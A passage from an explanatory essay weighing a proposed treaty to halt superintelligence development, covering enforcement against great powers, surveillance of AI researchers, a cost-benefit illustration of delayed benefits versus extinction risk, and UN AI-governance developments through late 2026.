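A great power might also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, where it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days. The other side would have to notice, decide what was happening and act within that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little warning if the chips still exist. Destroying them and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

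The other side may also be unwilling to act. The Baruch Plan failed partly because only a war could punish a great power. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would accept limited strikes as a last resort, and that chips concentrated at known sites are easier to disable. They cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

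Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that two powers that both feared superintelligence would seldom need punishing. The authority could then concentrate on smaller countries and companies, which the two together could easily coerce. This works only while both governments keep that fear. A new leader who did not share it could end the arrangement, and the treaty's penalties would probably be too weak to prevent that.

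### Surveillance and lost benefits

The treaty would let governments interview AI researchers, track where they work and watch what they do on their computers. Scher warns that officials could use these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course threatens liberty more, because superintelligence might give perhaps one to ten people control over everyone else.

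The reply is reasonable if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners. Otherwise people would be accepting definite surveillance to avoid a tyranny that might never happen. Close surveillance would at least cover a limited number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, though some 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions know the basics. If algorithms kept improving, officials would have a reason to watch more of these people.

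A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Suppose such AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, and the halt lasts 20 years. The delay would result in 200 million deaths. If building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the halt removes that danger, the halt saves 800 million lives on average. At a 2.5% chance of extinction, the halt would save as many lives on average as the delay would lose.

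These numbers are invented and leave out future generations, but they show why people who agree about the benefits can disagree about the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on a risk of about 10%, which many researchers accept and others consider far too high. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this risk. The treaty would preserve some of the benefits, since people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones.

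### The United Nations

The United Nations has no power to do any of this. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a forum for countries, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report there. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that governments can't review them, and perhaps strengthen them, until 2027 or 2028.

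The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before. Gill's office helped organise a summit on AI safety in Barbados, which was meant to promote practical cooperation rather than set formal rules.

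The two countries that matter most took opposite positions that month. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative told the Security Council that the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China may be sincere, but it has not had to give anything up so far, because American opposition means nobody has asked it to open its data centres to inspectors.

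In late November the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), 79 countries voted in favour, including China, India and Brazil, and 57 voted against. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The draft does not cover military AI. It calls for wider access to AI and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise it. Western governments particularly disliked its proposals on sharing technology.

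The full General Assembly takes up the draft in December 2026. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so approval would not limit which AI systems anyone may train. The second Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's findings to plan it.
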